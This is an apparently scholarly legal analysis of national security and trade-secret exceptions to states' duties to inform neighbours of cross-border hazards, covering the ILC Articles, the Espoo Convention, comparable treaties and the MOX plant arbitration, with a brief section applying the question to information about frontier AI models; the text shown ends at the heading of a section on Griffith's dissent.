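# National security and industrial secrecy exceptions to states' duties to inform each other of cross-border risks

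## The duty to inform a state at risk, and why it has exceptions

Under international law, a state has a duty to warn others when an activity on its territory could do them serious harm. Before licensing a chemical plant or a reactor near a border, a government has to assess the danger, tell the neighbouring state about it and hand over the technical information behind the assessment. Some of that information may be a military or commercial secret, so the main texts on the subject contain a secrecy exception, which lets a state withhold information to protect its security, industrial secrets or intellectual property.

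Two texts set out the duty in most detail. In 1991, governments meeting at Espoo, Finland, adopted the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (the Espoo Convention). In 2001, the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies and develops international law for the UN General Assembly, completed 19 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the ILC Articles). Both texts distinguish between the state of origin, which has the risky activity on its territory or under its control, and the affected state, which is likely to suffer significant harm from that activity.

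In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which the United Kingdom brought against Albania after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) derived a duty to warn from "elementary considerations of humanity". The International Law Commission (ILC) traced its own rule on notification to that judgment. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 prompted states to conclude a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that same year. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) also links the accident to the general rule that states adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which requires them to give states at risk prior and timely notice and relevant information, and to consult them early and in good faith. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju was the Commission's special rapporteur, the member in charge of the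 topic, when it finished the ILC Articles.

### From risk assessment to public warning

Under Articles 6 and 7, the state of origin must require prior authorisation for any activity that risks significant transboundary harm, and must base its decision on an assessment of that harm. The rule also covers activities with a small chance of causing grave harm. The International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on the articles leaves most other details to domestic law. The operator usually carries out the assessment under state guidelines, and the only required content is an evaluation of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states.

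If the assessment shows a risk, Article 8 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state in good time and send it the assessment, along with the available technical and other information on which it is based. The Commission interpreted "information" broadly, to include raw data such as fact sheets and statistics, the analysis that the state of origin used to judge the risk, and data that become available later. It interpreted "available" to mean that the state of origin only has to send what has already been produced about the activity, so if the assessment is thin, there is little to send. The state of origin must then wait up to six months for the affected state's reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. These duties apply to private projects as well as the state's own.

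Consultation comes next, under Article 9. Any of the states concerned can request it, and its purpose is to agree on measures that prevent the harm or at least reduce the risk. The Commission took its standard from the Lake Lanoux arbitration, a 1950s dispute between Spain and France over a French hydroelectric scheme, in which the tribunal held that consultations must be genuine and in good faith. The affected state has no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, though it must take the affected state's interests into account. The two sides weigh the factors in Article 10, including the degree of risk, the available means of prevention, the value of the activity to the state of origin and the cost of making it safer. As the Commission acknowledged, they cannot do this without the facts. Because the affected state cannot block the project, it has little to bargain with except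 information and argument, and missing information weakens its position considerably.

While the activity is running, Article 12 requires each side to pass on, in a timely manner, any information it has that would help to prevent harm. This duty can continue after the activity ends, and the Commission gives the example of nuclear waste that remains after a plant has closed. Under Article 13, the states concerned must also tell the people at risk, on both sides of the border, about the activity, its dangers and the harm it might do, and must ask for their views. The affected state must inform its own public before it answers the notification. The Commission conceded that confidentiality may limit how far the public can take part. In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state without delay and by the fastest means it has.

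The Espoo procedure, set out in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017 printing), is similar but leaves less to the discretion of the state of origin. For the activities listed in an appendix, such as oil refineries, thermal power stations and uranium enrichment plants, the state of origin must carry out an environmental impact assessment before it decides whether to allow them. It must notify the affected state as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. If the affected state wants to take part, it receives the assessment documentation. A second appendix sets the minimum contents, including alternatives to the project, the methods and assumptions behind the predictions, and gaps in knowledge. After the two states consult, the state of origin must send the affected state its final decision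 and the reasons for it. If important new information appears before work starts, whichever state has it must inform the other at once. Either state can later ask for talks on whether to monitor the project's actual effects.

### What binds whom

The Espoo Convention is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. It entered into force on 10 September 1997 and has 45 parties, including the European Union, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. It began as a regional treaty, but in 2001 the parties adopted an amendment to open it to the rest of the world. The amendment entered into force on 26 August 2014, according to IISD (2014), a sustainable-development institute. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* lists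 40 parties to the amendment.

The ILC Articles are not binding. The Commission recommended that states turn them into a convention. The General Assembly took note of them, and in 2007 it commended them to the attention of governments without committing itself to further action. According to the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee approved, without a vote, a draft resolution that commends the articles "once again", asks governments whether they want a convention, and puts the item on the agenda of the eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. In the committee's 2022 debate, according to a United Nations press account, delegates weighed a legal framework based on the texts against keeping them as non-binding standards of conduct.

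Courts have used the articles sparingly. The United Nations' *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2013), a Secretariat compilation, contains only five international decisions that refer to the articles or their earlier drafts, and one of those references comes from a dissenting judge. Most governments that answered the Secretariat's inquiry knew of no case in which they had relied on the articles. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, which Argentina brought over a mill on the river it shares with Uruguay, Uruguay invoked the articles to narrow its own duties, arguing that an assessment need not deal with remote or purely speculative risks. Jurists still treat the articles as a reference point, and the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, recalled them in a resolution alongside that year's ICJ opinion on climate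 change.

Customary law, which binds states through their general practice and their acceptance of it as law, adds duties to prevent significant transboundary harm and to cooperate. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ found that an impact assessment may now count as a requirement of general international law where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a climate resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*). The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution's text, as circulated by the United Nations (2026), includes the customary duty of prevention with a "stringent" standard of diligence.

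### Why states wanted exceptions

Defence is the most obvious reason for these exceptions. A description of a military site that is detailed enough for a neighbouring state to judge the risk of an accident may also help an enemy plan an attack, and the neighbour is sometimes the enemy. A government that had to choose between its security and its duty to inform would probably choose security.

The need to protect industrial secrets is another reason for exceptions. An industrial secret, or trade secret, is business or technical information that domestic law protects because it is valuable and not public. The Commission thought it highly probable that some activities covered by the articles would use sophisticated technology protected in this way. A firm that expects a foreign ministry, and then a foreign competitor, to learn about its process has less reason to invest in it. The firm may also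 become less candid with its own regulator, which would leave the state of origin with less information to pass on.

Exceptions also make states more willing to accept a duty to inform. The history of the ILC Articles gives this some support. Pemmaraju reports that many members of the Commission opposed any compulsory settlement of disputes, and that they could agree only on compulsory fact-finding. Governments also disagreed for years over liability and over how specific the duty of care should be, so secrecy was not the only obstacle to a treaty. But the Articles include a secrecy exception and still have not become a convention after a quarter of a century, and a text without one seems unlikely to have done better.

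In Article 14, the Commission allowed the state of origin to withhold certain protected information but still required it to cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible. How much an exception disadvantages the affected state depends on what this remaining duty requires.

### Why the exceptions are dangerous

The Commission noted in its commentary on Article 12 that the state where a risk originates is normally the one that learns information useful for prevention. A secrecy exception therefore lets the party with the strongest interest in playing down the danger choose what to reveal. Because the affected state cannot see the withheld material, it cannot easily tell whether the material is really secret or just embarrassing.

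Under Article 11, a state that suspects a danger but has received no notification may ask the state of origin to apply Article 8. It must support the request with a documented explanation, and the Commission wanted a serious and substantiated belief, well beyond vague apprehension. The state therefore needs some facts before it can demand others. If it meets this standard, it is entitled to written reasons for any refusal, consultations on request and, during them, feasible steps to reduce the risk, including a temporary suspension of the activity where appropriate. The Espoo Convention makes it easier for a suspicious state to get information. For a listed activity, the states must exchange enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely, and if they disagree, either one may put that question to an inquiry commission.

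States that fail to inform have also faced few legal consequences. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the topic, proposed that a failure to inform or consult should give the other state no right of action by itself. His successor, Julio Barboza, dropped that wording but still tied redress to actual harm. The ICJ was somewhat firmer in Pulp Mills. Pemmaraju recounts that Uruguay had authorised construction without informing and engaging Argentina as their 1975 river treaty required. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its substantive ones, and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. Although the ruling concerned one bilateral treaty, a government deciding whether to inform another state could conclude from it that silence risks little more than a reprimand unless harm is proved.

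Sometimes the state of origin does not have the facts itself. Pemmaraju describes how the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide, shaped the drafting of the articles. Developing countries objected that they could not find out the risks of plants that multinational companies ran on their soil. Barboza first proposed to hold a state to the articles only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, about the activity. He later proposed to presume that knowledge unless the evidence indicated otherwise, which did not satisfy those countries. In such cases a company holds the secret, and the government has to obtain it from the company before it can inform a neighbour.

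### The same conflict over AI models

Much of this carries over to artificial intelligence, where private companies also hold most of the facts. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer produces it in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model. People often measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

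A foreign government worried about such a model would want the evaluation results first, then probably the training compute and a description of the safeguards. It would have little need for the weights, and a copy of them in a second country would itself be a hazard. Even the evaluation results are sensitive. A report that a model can penetrate a certain kind of network warns the states that run such networks, but a rival could also learn from it what the host state can now do to those networks. The developer may also regard its training methods and compute figures as trade secrets.

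It is unsettled whether the ILC Articles, which cover harm through "physical consequences", apply to AI at all. But even if states did owe each other information about dangerous AI models, under the Articles or a new agreement, the state that hosts the developer could answer almost any request by invoking national security or industrial secrecy. Would that defeat the duty, or could the affected state still learn enough to protect itself?

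## How the exception clauses are worded

Article 14 of the ILC Articles, headed "National security and industrial secrets", lets the state of origin withhold data and information that are vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concern intellectual property. The same sentence still requires the state of origin to cooperate in good faith with the affected state and provide as much information as possible under the circumstances.

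The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary calls Article 14 a "narrow exception" and lists the duties it limits: to notify (Article 8), to exchange information (Article 12) and to inform the public (Article 13). The list leaves out Article 11, on requests from a state that has received no notification, and Article 17, on emergencies. On the Commission's account, a government could not cite secrecy to withhold information about an accident in progress. But the text of Article 14 does not contain this limit, so a government could argue from its wording, despite the commentary, that the exception also covers emergencies.

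### Article 14 phrase by phrase

"Vital" is the strictest requirement in the clause. A document can be sensitive, or embarrassing to release, without being vital to national security. For a munitions depot near a border, the positions of the guards and alarms would probably qualify, but it would be much harder to justify withholding the distance at which an explosion would kill people. The Commission did not define the word, and lawyers disagree about how far a court may second-guess a state's own view of its security.

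The national security exception in Article 14 covers the security of the state of origin, and only that state may use it. An affected state must also share what it knows, such as satellite images that show a fault at the plant, and Article 14 gives it no right to withhold this information.

The exception for industrial secrets also requires the information to be "vital" to protecting the secret. This covers more than the secret itself. For example, a competitor who learned how much of each raw material a plant consumes might be able to work out the process. According to the International Law Commission, domestic law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret. A legislature can therefore enlarge the category, but it can't so easily decide, for the purposes of an international rule, that a document is vital to protecting the secret.

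The exception covers information "vital to" national security or the protection of industrial secrets, but it also covers any information "concerning intellectual property", whether or not it is important or secret. That makes the intellectual property part the widest, even though the Commission described the whole exception as narrow.

The Commission made the problem worse when it wrote that industrial secrets are part of intellectual property rights and that it used both terms to give "sufficient coverage". If so, every industrial secret also concerns intellectual property, and a state that cannot show that a document is vital to protecting a secret can withhold it on the ground that it concerns intellectual property. The word "vital" would then limit only national security claims.

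Read literally, the phrase has odd results, because it covers the contents of a published patent, which anyone can read, and most written reports, which are under copyright. These include the impact assessment itself. A state could hardly claim in good faith that the author's copyright excuses it from sending the assessment, because nothing would be left of the duty. The commentary suggests a more sensible reading by referring to information "protected by intellectual property rights". Copyright protects the wording of a report and not the facts in it, so on that reading the state would still have to send the facts to the affected state. The Commission probably meant this, but the reading depends on the commentary, and a government that wanted to withhold information would rely on the text of the article instead.

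The International Law Commission explained "good faith" most fully in connection with consultations. In the commentary to its 1998 draft, it relied on the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, in which the ICJ required negotiations to be meaningful, which they are not when a party insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. The Commission also cited the ICJ's 1974 Fisheries Jurisdiction judgment, which requires each party to have reasonable regard to the other's legal rights. If the same standard applies to secrecy, a state that answered every question with the same refusal, without ever considering a partial or more general answer, would breach Article 14 even if each document really was secret.

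Article 14 requires the state of origin to provide "as much information as possible", qualified by "under the circumstances". The Commission explains that the circumstances are "the conditions invoked for withholding the information". On this reading, a state that withholds a chemical process as an industrial secret may leave out whatever would reveal the process, but may not omit other information because it is expensive to compile or would alarm the neighbour's population. This limit on withholding would work better if the state of origin had to explain itself. The word "invoked" implies that it must at least name its ground, but Article 14, unlike Article 11, does not require it to document its reasons.

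### What the state of origin still has to give

The Commission gave two examples of what "as much information as possible" includes: a general description of the risk, and the type and extent of harm the affected state may be exposed to. These appear only in the commentary, and only as examples, so they are better evidence of a minimum than of a full list.

How useful the minimum is depends on what a description of "the risk" must contain. Barboza (1993), in *Ninth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, defined risk as the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the severity of its impact. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) similarly explains, in discussing assessments, that affected states need to know the possible harmful effects and the probabilities of harm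 to evaluate the risk. A description that mentioned a possible gas leak but not its likelihood would therefore omit one of the two elements of the risk. An affected state has a good argument that the minimum includes some estimate of probability, even if the state of origin gives only a range.

The minimum does not clearly include the likely causes of an accident, the quantities of dangerous material on the site or the safeguards. Without these, the affected state can't check the description it has received or propose better safeguards in consultations. States agreed on a more specific list in the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That convention applies only after an accident, but the list in its Article 5 includes the facility involved, the assumed cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather data needed to forecast its path, and the protective measures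 taken outside the site. Article 14 has no such list, perhaps because the ILC Articles cover every kind of hazardous activity and no single list would suit them all.

The remaining duty also benefits only the affected state. Article 14 limits the duty to inform the public too, but it does not require states to give the public as much information as possible. People who live near the plant have to rely on their own government to pass on information it may have received in confidence.

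### How the text changed between 1993 and 2001

The clause is based on an exception that the Commission drafted in 1988 for its articles on international watercourses. That exception covered only information vital to national defence or security. The Commission reasoned that a state may withhold such information but should not leave its neighbour with no information about a project's possible effects. Barboza acknowledged that rules for rivers do not always suit other activities, but he thought that this reasoning did, and he proposed a similar clause that also covered industrial secrets. His version left the state of origin with only a weak duty to cooperate in good faith in providing "any information that it is able to provide, depending on the circumstances".

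Barboza had other models, including Principle 6 of a set of UN environmental guidelines on shared natural resources, which the General Assembly in 1979 asked states to use. Principle 6 covers cases in which national legislation or an international convention prevents a state from passing on information. The withholding state must then cooperate with the other state to find "a satisfactory solution". Because this duty concerns the result, a state could satisfy it by moving the plant or adding a safeguard, which in some cases would help the neighbour more than another document. Barboza kept the element of good faith and dropped the aim of reaching a solution, although the separate duty to consult partly overlaps with that aim.

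Some members of the Commission welcomed the clause but worried that states would use it to evade the whole scheme of prevention. They suggested defining "national security" and "industrial secrets" narrowly, strengthening the second half of the clause, and adding a reference to good-neighbourliness (International Law Commission, 1993). A more basic objection was that the exception would heighten inequality between states, presumably because those with the most advanced industry and the largest armed forces have the most to classify. It might also defeat the duty to cooperate, because it let the state of origin decide what to send and whether to send anything. A neighbour that expected this might not ask for consultations.

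Other members disagreed in the same session. Some argued that the state of origin need not share the conclusions of its assessment and could instead describe its legislation and the measures it had taken to enforce it. Others feared that affected states would use their procedural rights to interfere in the economic and industrial policy of the state of origin. These disagreements made it unlikely that members would adopt a precise and narrow definition of secrecy.

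The critics did get a stronger second half of the clause. In 1996 a working group under Barboza changed the remaining duty to providing "as much information as can be provided under the circumstances". The earlier phrase, "any information that it is able to provide", could have covered a token document, while "as much" at least implies that the state must give all it can. The International Law Commission also published the two examples of minimum content with this draft, but did not define the two kinds of secret or mention good-neighbourliness. The full Commission did not debate the working group's text in detail before it went to governments for comment.

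The 1998 draft kept the 1996 wording, but the International Law Commission changed the commentary from saying that the article "relies on" good faith cooperation to saying that it "essentially encourages and relies on" such cooperation. "Encourages" is an odd verb to use when the state of origin "shall cooperate", and it gives a reluctant government a reason to treat the duty as advice.

The reference to intellectual property was added last, between the 1998 draft and the final text of 2001. The International Law Commission reviewed the draft in 2000, in a working group in May and in a July debate on a new report by the rapporteur. The only reason for the addition in the final commentary is the one about sufficient coverage. The Commission may have borrowed the term from the environmental treaties that it cited as precedents, but those treaties use it more narrowly. The 1992 convention on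 industrial accidents, for example, protects "industrial and commercial secrecy, including intellectual property", so intellectual property matters there only as a form of secrecy, whereas in Article 14 it is a separate ground for withholding information.

The Commission called the exception narrow in 1996, when the clause covered only national security and industrial secrets, and still called it narrow in 2001, after adding the widest ground. The final text did strengthen the remaining duty slightly by changing "as can be provided" to "as possible", which makes it a little harder for a state to treat its own unwillingness as an obstacle.

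### The Espoo Convention has no remaining duty

Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention preserves the parties' right to apply national laws, regulations, administrative provisions or accepted legal practices that protect information if supplying it would harm industrial and commercial secrecy or national security. The clause does not mention good faith or giving as much information as possible, and it does not require a state to offer a summary in place of what it withholds.

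Article 14 requires a state that withholds information to still provide "as much information as possible", but Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention does not. The International Law Commission took this duty from its own draft on watercourses. It cited Article 2(8) as a precedent for Article 14 and described the protection as "similar", but the similarity lies in the interests that the two clauses protect.

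Espoo is stricter than Article 14 in one respect. The state of origin needs a legal basis in its national system for withholding information, and disclosure must be harmful to the protected interest. Under Article 14, a state can claim national security without pointing to any law. But a legal basis is not hard to find, since "accepted legal practices" may include unwritten ones and a government can ask its parliament for a wider secrecy law.

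The rest of the Convention still applies to any information that the national law does not protect. The assessment documentation must describe the project, its purpose and the measures to reduce its impact, and must include a non-technical summary. A state that keeps a reactor's design secret must still give its neighbour these items to the extent that they do not reveal the design. In an ordinary industrial case, the affected state may therefore receive more than the general description required under Article 14. In a defence case it may receive far less, because the national law may protect the description too, and Article 2(8) sets no minimum that the state of origin must disclose.

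General treaty law also requires states to perform their treaties, including Espoo, in good faith. An Espoo party that used a secrecy law purely as a pretext would be in breach. But the good-faith rule governs how a state uses its right to withhold information, and it doesn't obviously create a duty to supply something else instead.

### Other treaties and the EU directive

Most comparable texts follow one of these two patterns or add safeguards of their own. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, which grew out of the Commission's drafts, covers the use of shared rivers. The UN Economic Commission for Europe produced the 1992 Water Convention on shared rivers and lakes, the 1992 Industrial Accidents Convention on accidents with cross-border effects, and the 1998 Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to environmental information. The 1992 OSPAR Convention protects the marine environment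 of the North-East Atlantic. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety commits its parties to meet safety standards for civil nuclear plants and to submit reports for the other parties to review. The EU's environmental impact assessment directive applies rules like Espoo's between member states.

| Clause | Protected interest | Threshold | Who defines the secret | Remaining duty | Duty to give reasons |
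|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Articles, Article 14 | National security; industrial secrets; intellectual property | "Vital" for security and industrial secrets; "concerning" for intellectual property | Domestic law, normally, for industrial secrets; no rule for security | Good faith cooperation and as much information as possible | None |
| Espoo Convention, Article 2(8) | Industrial and commercial secrecy; national security | Supply would be prejudicial | National law and accepted legal practice | None | None |
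| Watercourses Convention, Article 31 | National defence or security only | Vital | No rule | Good faith cooperation towards as much information as possible | None |
| Water Convention, Article 8 | Industrial and commercial secrecy, including intellectual property; national security | Information related to the interest | National legal systems and applicable supranational rules | None | None |
| Industrial Accidents Convention, Article 22 | The same, plus personal data | Information related to the interest | National law, accepted legal practice and applicable international rules | None | None |
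| OSPAR Convention, Article 9(3)–(4) | A long list, including national defence, public security, international relations and commercial confidentiality | The request affects the interest | National legislation and applicable international rules | None stated | Yes |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 4(4) | A similar list | Disclosure would adversely affect the interest | National law for commercial confidentiality; refusals are open to review | Relevant emissions data despite commercial confidentiality; any part that can be separated | Yes |
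| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 27 | Personal data; intellectual property and commercial confidentiality; national security and the physical protection of nuclear sites | None beyond national law | Each party's own law | None | None |
| EU environmental assessment directive, Article 10 | Commercial and industrial confidentiality, including intellectual property; the public interest | Whatever limit national law imposes | Law of the member state where the developer proposes the project | None in the article | None in the article |

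The OSPAR and Aarhus clauses protect information from individuals and organisations that ask for it, while the others mainly concern what governments tell each other. This difference explains much of the last column, because laws that give citizens a right to information usually require officials to justify a refusal, and governments have been slower to accept the same duty towards each other. The Aarhus Convention also requires authorities to interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly and to take account of the public interest in disclosure.

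The Industrial Accidents Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety both require a state that receives protected information to keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which the sender supplied it. This makes sharing secret information safer, but the state that holds the information still decides whether to share it.

### What a reluctant state can do under each clause

Suppose a government wants to tell its neighbour as little as possible about a new pesticide plant near the border. The plant's operator uses a secret process, and an assessment has found a small chance of a toxic release.

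If the ILC Articles applied, the government could tell its neighbour in one page that toxic gas might escape and might kill people within a certain distance, and withhold everything else as vital to protecting the operator's process. That page would arguably satisfy the Commission's examples. The neighbour could reply that the quantities stored on the site have nothing to do with the process, or that a proper description of the risk includes its probability, but it would have to argue this without seeing the assessment. If the government claimed intellectual property instead, the neighbour could no longer object that the information was not vital. The neighbour's last resort under Article 19 is an impartial fact-finding commission, which it can demand if the two states have not agreed on another way to settle the dispute within six months. Both governments would have to consider the commission's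 report in good faith, but neither would have to follow it. The Articles do not settle whether the state of origin could refuse to show the fact-finding commission the same documents.

Under the Watercourses Convention, the government could not cite the operator's trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. It would have to argue that information about a pesticide plant is vital to its national defence or security, which few neighbours would believe. It could make that argument much more easily about a munitions factory on the same river, and the result would be about the same as under the ILC Articles. The Convention's narrow list of protected interests helps the neighbour more than the wording about good faith does.

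A government deciding what to withhold under Espoo, the Water Convention or the Industrial Accidents Convention would look first at its own statutes. If its trade secrets law covers the process, the stored quantities and the accident scenarios, the government can leave all three out of the documentation and need not write a replacement. Under Espoo it must be able to say that disclosure would do harm, but under the other two conventions the information only has to relate to industrial secrecy, as most documents about a chemical plant do. If the law is too narrow, the government can amend it, and the neighbouring state would have to prove that it did so in bad faith. The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives a government at least as much discretion, since Article 27 protects whatever national law protects and lists types of information only as examples.

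When one member state sends another information about a project under the EU directive, the secrecy rules of the state hosting the project apply, even if the neighbour's laws are more open. The other instruments do not specify whose rules apply. A host state would find it harder to maintain a strict secrecy law than under Espoo, however, because Article 10 applies without prejudice to the EU's separate directive on public access to environmental information, which contains tests like those of the Aarhus Convention.

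Under the OSPAR clause, the government would have to give reasons for refusing. It could still choose from a long list of grounds and keep its reasons short, but the person who asked could contest the stated ground. Ireland relied on this part of the treaty when it sued the United Kingdom over reports on a nuclear fuel plant.

The Aarhus Convention gives the government the least room to withhold information. The government would have to release the parts of a document that are not secret, disclose emissions data relevant to protecting the environment even if the operator calls them confidential, and accept review of its refusal. The emissions rule may help less with the risk of an accident than with routine pollution, since there are no emissions to disclose before a leak happens. The Convention also forbids discrimination by nationality or residence, so people across the border can use it.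 A resident of the neighbouring state who asked for the plant's safety report could therefore get more of it, and a better explanation of what was left out, than the neighbouring government could through the Espoo procedure.

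## The MOX plant case: when the information falls outside the duty altogether

A state needs a secrecy exception only for information that it would otherwise have to disclose. In 2003, the United Kingdom won an arbitration against Ireland because the tribunal found that the treaty's disclosure duty did not cover the information Ireland wanted. Ireland had asked for the full text of two reports on a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. The British government had removed figures from both reports to protect the plant's operator. Ireland relied on Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, which requires each party's authorities to make certain information about the sea available to anyone who asks. The tribunal dismissed Ireland's claims in its final award, *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (Permanent Court of Arbitration,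 2003), without deciding whether any of the figures were confidential.

### The plant and the two reports

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which the British government wholly owned, built the plant to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides for nuclear reactors. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and BNFL had a reprocessing plant on the same site. It applied for permission to build the MOX plant in 1993 and finished construction in 1996. In 1997 the European Commission, which reviews plans for radioactive waste under the Euratom treaty on atomic energy, concluded that normal discharges from the plant would have a negligible effect on health in other member states, the nearest of which was Ireland, 184 kilometres away.

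In its main written pleading, Ireland (2002) accepted that, on the limited information it had, the MOX plant's own discharges would be relatively low. It worried mainly that demand for MOX fuel would increase activity at the reprocessing plant, which discharged far more radioactivity into the Irish Sea. It also worried about ships carrying plutonium and MOX fuel past its coast.

The plant's profits became a legal issue because, under Euratom law, a member state may approve a new practice that exposes people to radiation only if its economic, social or other benefits justify the harm to health. The British authorities consulted the public on this question five times between 1997 and 2001.

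After the first consultation, in early 1997, several respondents complained that BNFL had published too little commercial information to justify the plant. The Environment Agency, the regulator, hired PA Consulting Group (PA) to examine the business case and published a redacted version of PA's report for a second consultation in early 1998. Ministers later decided that the redactions went further than necessary and released a fuller version for a third consultation in the summer of 1999. The process stopped that autumn after it emerged that workers at BNFL's smaller demonstration plant had falsified measurements of fuel pellets. A fourth consultation, on a revised business case, began in March 2001. The government also hired another consulting firm, Arthur D. Little (ADL), to write a new report, and published a redacted version for the fifth consultation that summer. Ministers approved the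 manufacture of MOX fuel on 3 October 2001, and BNFL commissioned the plant on 20 December.

PA proposed the redactions to its own report after consulting BNFL, and the Environment Agency made the final decision. Under its written criteria, PA withheld information that would help competitors win market share, compare their operations with BNFL's, take BNFL's customers or enter the market. It also withheld anything that would let customers or competitors understand the "specific economics and processes" of the MOX business, or that would breach confidentiality terms in BNFL's contracts. On security grounds, it withheld the quantities, locations and movements of plutonium. Where PA cut a passage, it printed a box describing the missing material and giving the criterion for removing it. In some places it replaced a figure with a word such as "significant" or "minor".

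PA wanted the public to be able to review the strength of BNFL's economic case, but its rule against revealing the specific economics of the business made this difficult. The criteria also included no test for weighing the harm to BNFL against the public's interest in the figures. Still, PA explained its redactions, and a reader could tell what kind of information was missing.

For the second report, the government told ADL to form its own view of what was commercially sensitive. BNFL objected to ADL's proposed version, and ministers settled the redactions themselves. They cut whatever they thought would do "unreasonable damage" to BNFL's business or to the economic case for the plant. Protecting the economic case is a strange reason for secrecy, since ADL's task was to test that case. The ministers may have meant only that publication would hurt BNFL in price negotiations, but their wording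 also covers any facts that showed the plant to be a poor investment. As Ireland pointed out, the government was also BNFL's only shareholder, so it was protecting its own financial interests.

PA estimated that operating the plant would produce a net benefit of about £230 million on average, and ADL put it at between £199 million and £216 million. Both left out the cost of construction, about £470 million by ADL's estimate, because BNFL had already spent the money. Ireland could read these estimates but could not check them against the sales volumes, prices and operating costs behind them.

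### What Ireland asked for

Ireland asked for the full PA report several times and first invoked the OSPAR Convention in May 2000. The British government took five months to refuse, although Article 9 sets a two-month limit. Ireland began the arbitration in June 2001 and later added the ADL report to its claim. It sorted the missing information into 14 categories, and by its account the United Kingdom had claimed commercial confidentiality for only four of them. The table groups the categories by how they might relate to the sea.

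| Information that Ireland sought | Confidentiality claimed, by Ireland's account | Possible bearing on the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Annual production capacity; time needed to reach it; maximum throughput | Capacity only | The scale of discharges |
| Life span of the plant | No | How long discharges would continue |
| Percentage of plutonium already on site | No | How much more reprocessing or shipping the plant would need |
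| Transport arrangements for plutonium and MOX fuel; likely number of transports | Number only | The risk of an accident at sea |
| Sales volumes; probability of higher sales; probability of winning large recycling contracts; estimated demand; firm contracts | Sales volumes only | How much fuel the plant would make, and so indirectly the scale of discharges |
| Price of MOX fuel | Yes | Only through the economic case for the plant |
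| Number of employees | No | Only through the economic case for the plant |

In its reply, the United Kingdom raised three defences. It first argued that Article 9 only obliged it to set up a domestic system for handling requests, which it had done. Failing that, it argued that the missing information was not of the kind Article 9 covers. Finally, it invoked confidentiality and argued that the arbitrators should review only whether it had acted within its permitted discretion. At the hearing in October 2002, the two governments agreed to concentrate on the first two defences and to hold a further hearing on confidentiality only if Ireland won on both.

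### Why the tribunal never reached confidentiality

Ireland won the argument about domestic systems. Lord Mustill, appointed by the United Kingdom, and Gavan Griffith, appointed by Ireland, held that the United Kingdom actually had to disclose any information that Article 9 covered. The chairman, W. Michael Reisman, disagreed and would have left individual refusals to British law, partly because arbitration between states, which took just over two years in this case, could not produce an answer within two months.

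Lord Mustill sided with Reisman on coverage, and Griffith dissented. Article 9(2) covers "any available information" on three subjects: the state of the maritime area, activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect it", and those that states introduce "in accordance with the Convention". The majority looked only at Ireland's 14 categories and not at the figures themselves, because they thought they would need to examine the content only to rule on confidentiality. They thought it "manifest" that none of the categories was information on the state of the maritime area.

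Ireland mainly argued that the reports concerned an activity likely to affect the sea, because without the ADL report there would be no discharges from the MOX plant. The majority called this reasoning "inclusive causality" and rejected it, because it would make anything that helped an activity to happen, however remotely, part of the activity. They also read the words "adversely" and "likely" as excluding activities with no harmful effect on the sea. Ireland had argued about how directly the reports were connected with the discharges, but in the majority's view it had not shown that harm was likely.

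The majority also interpreted "available" to mean that a state must disclose information it has already gathered, but a requester cannot make it collect or process anything new. They compared this with a 1993 European convention on civil liability for environmental damage, which covers information that public authorities hold. The interpretation did not affect the result, since the government had both reports, but it matters for other cases because the International Law Commission read "available" in Article 8 of the ILC Articles in much the same way.

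On this reading, a state that never studies a risk has nothing to disclose about it. The PA and ADL reports existed because Euratom law required the United Kingdom to justify the plant, and because respondents to the first consultation had asked for more evidence. A government without such a duty could rely on informal assurances from the company and truthfully tell its neighbour that it had no report. An affected state's access to information may therefore depend more on a separate rule that requires someone to produce it than on the disclosure clause.

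### Griffith's dissent

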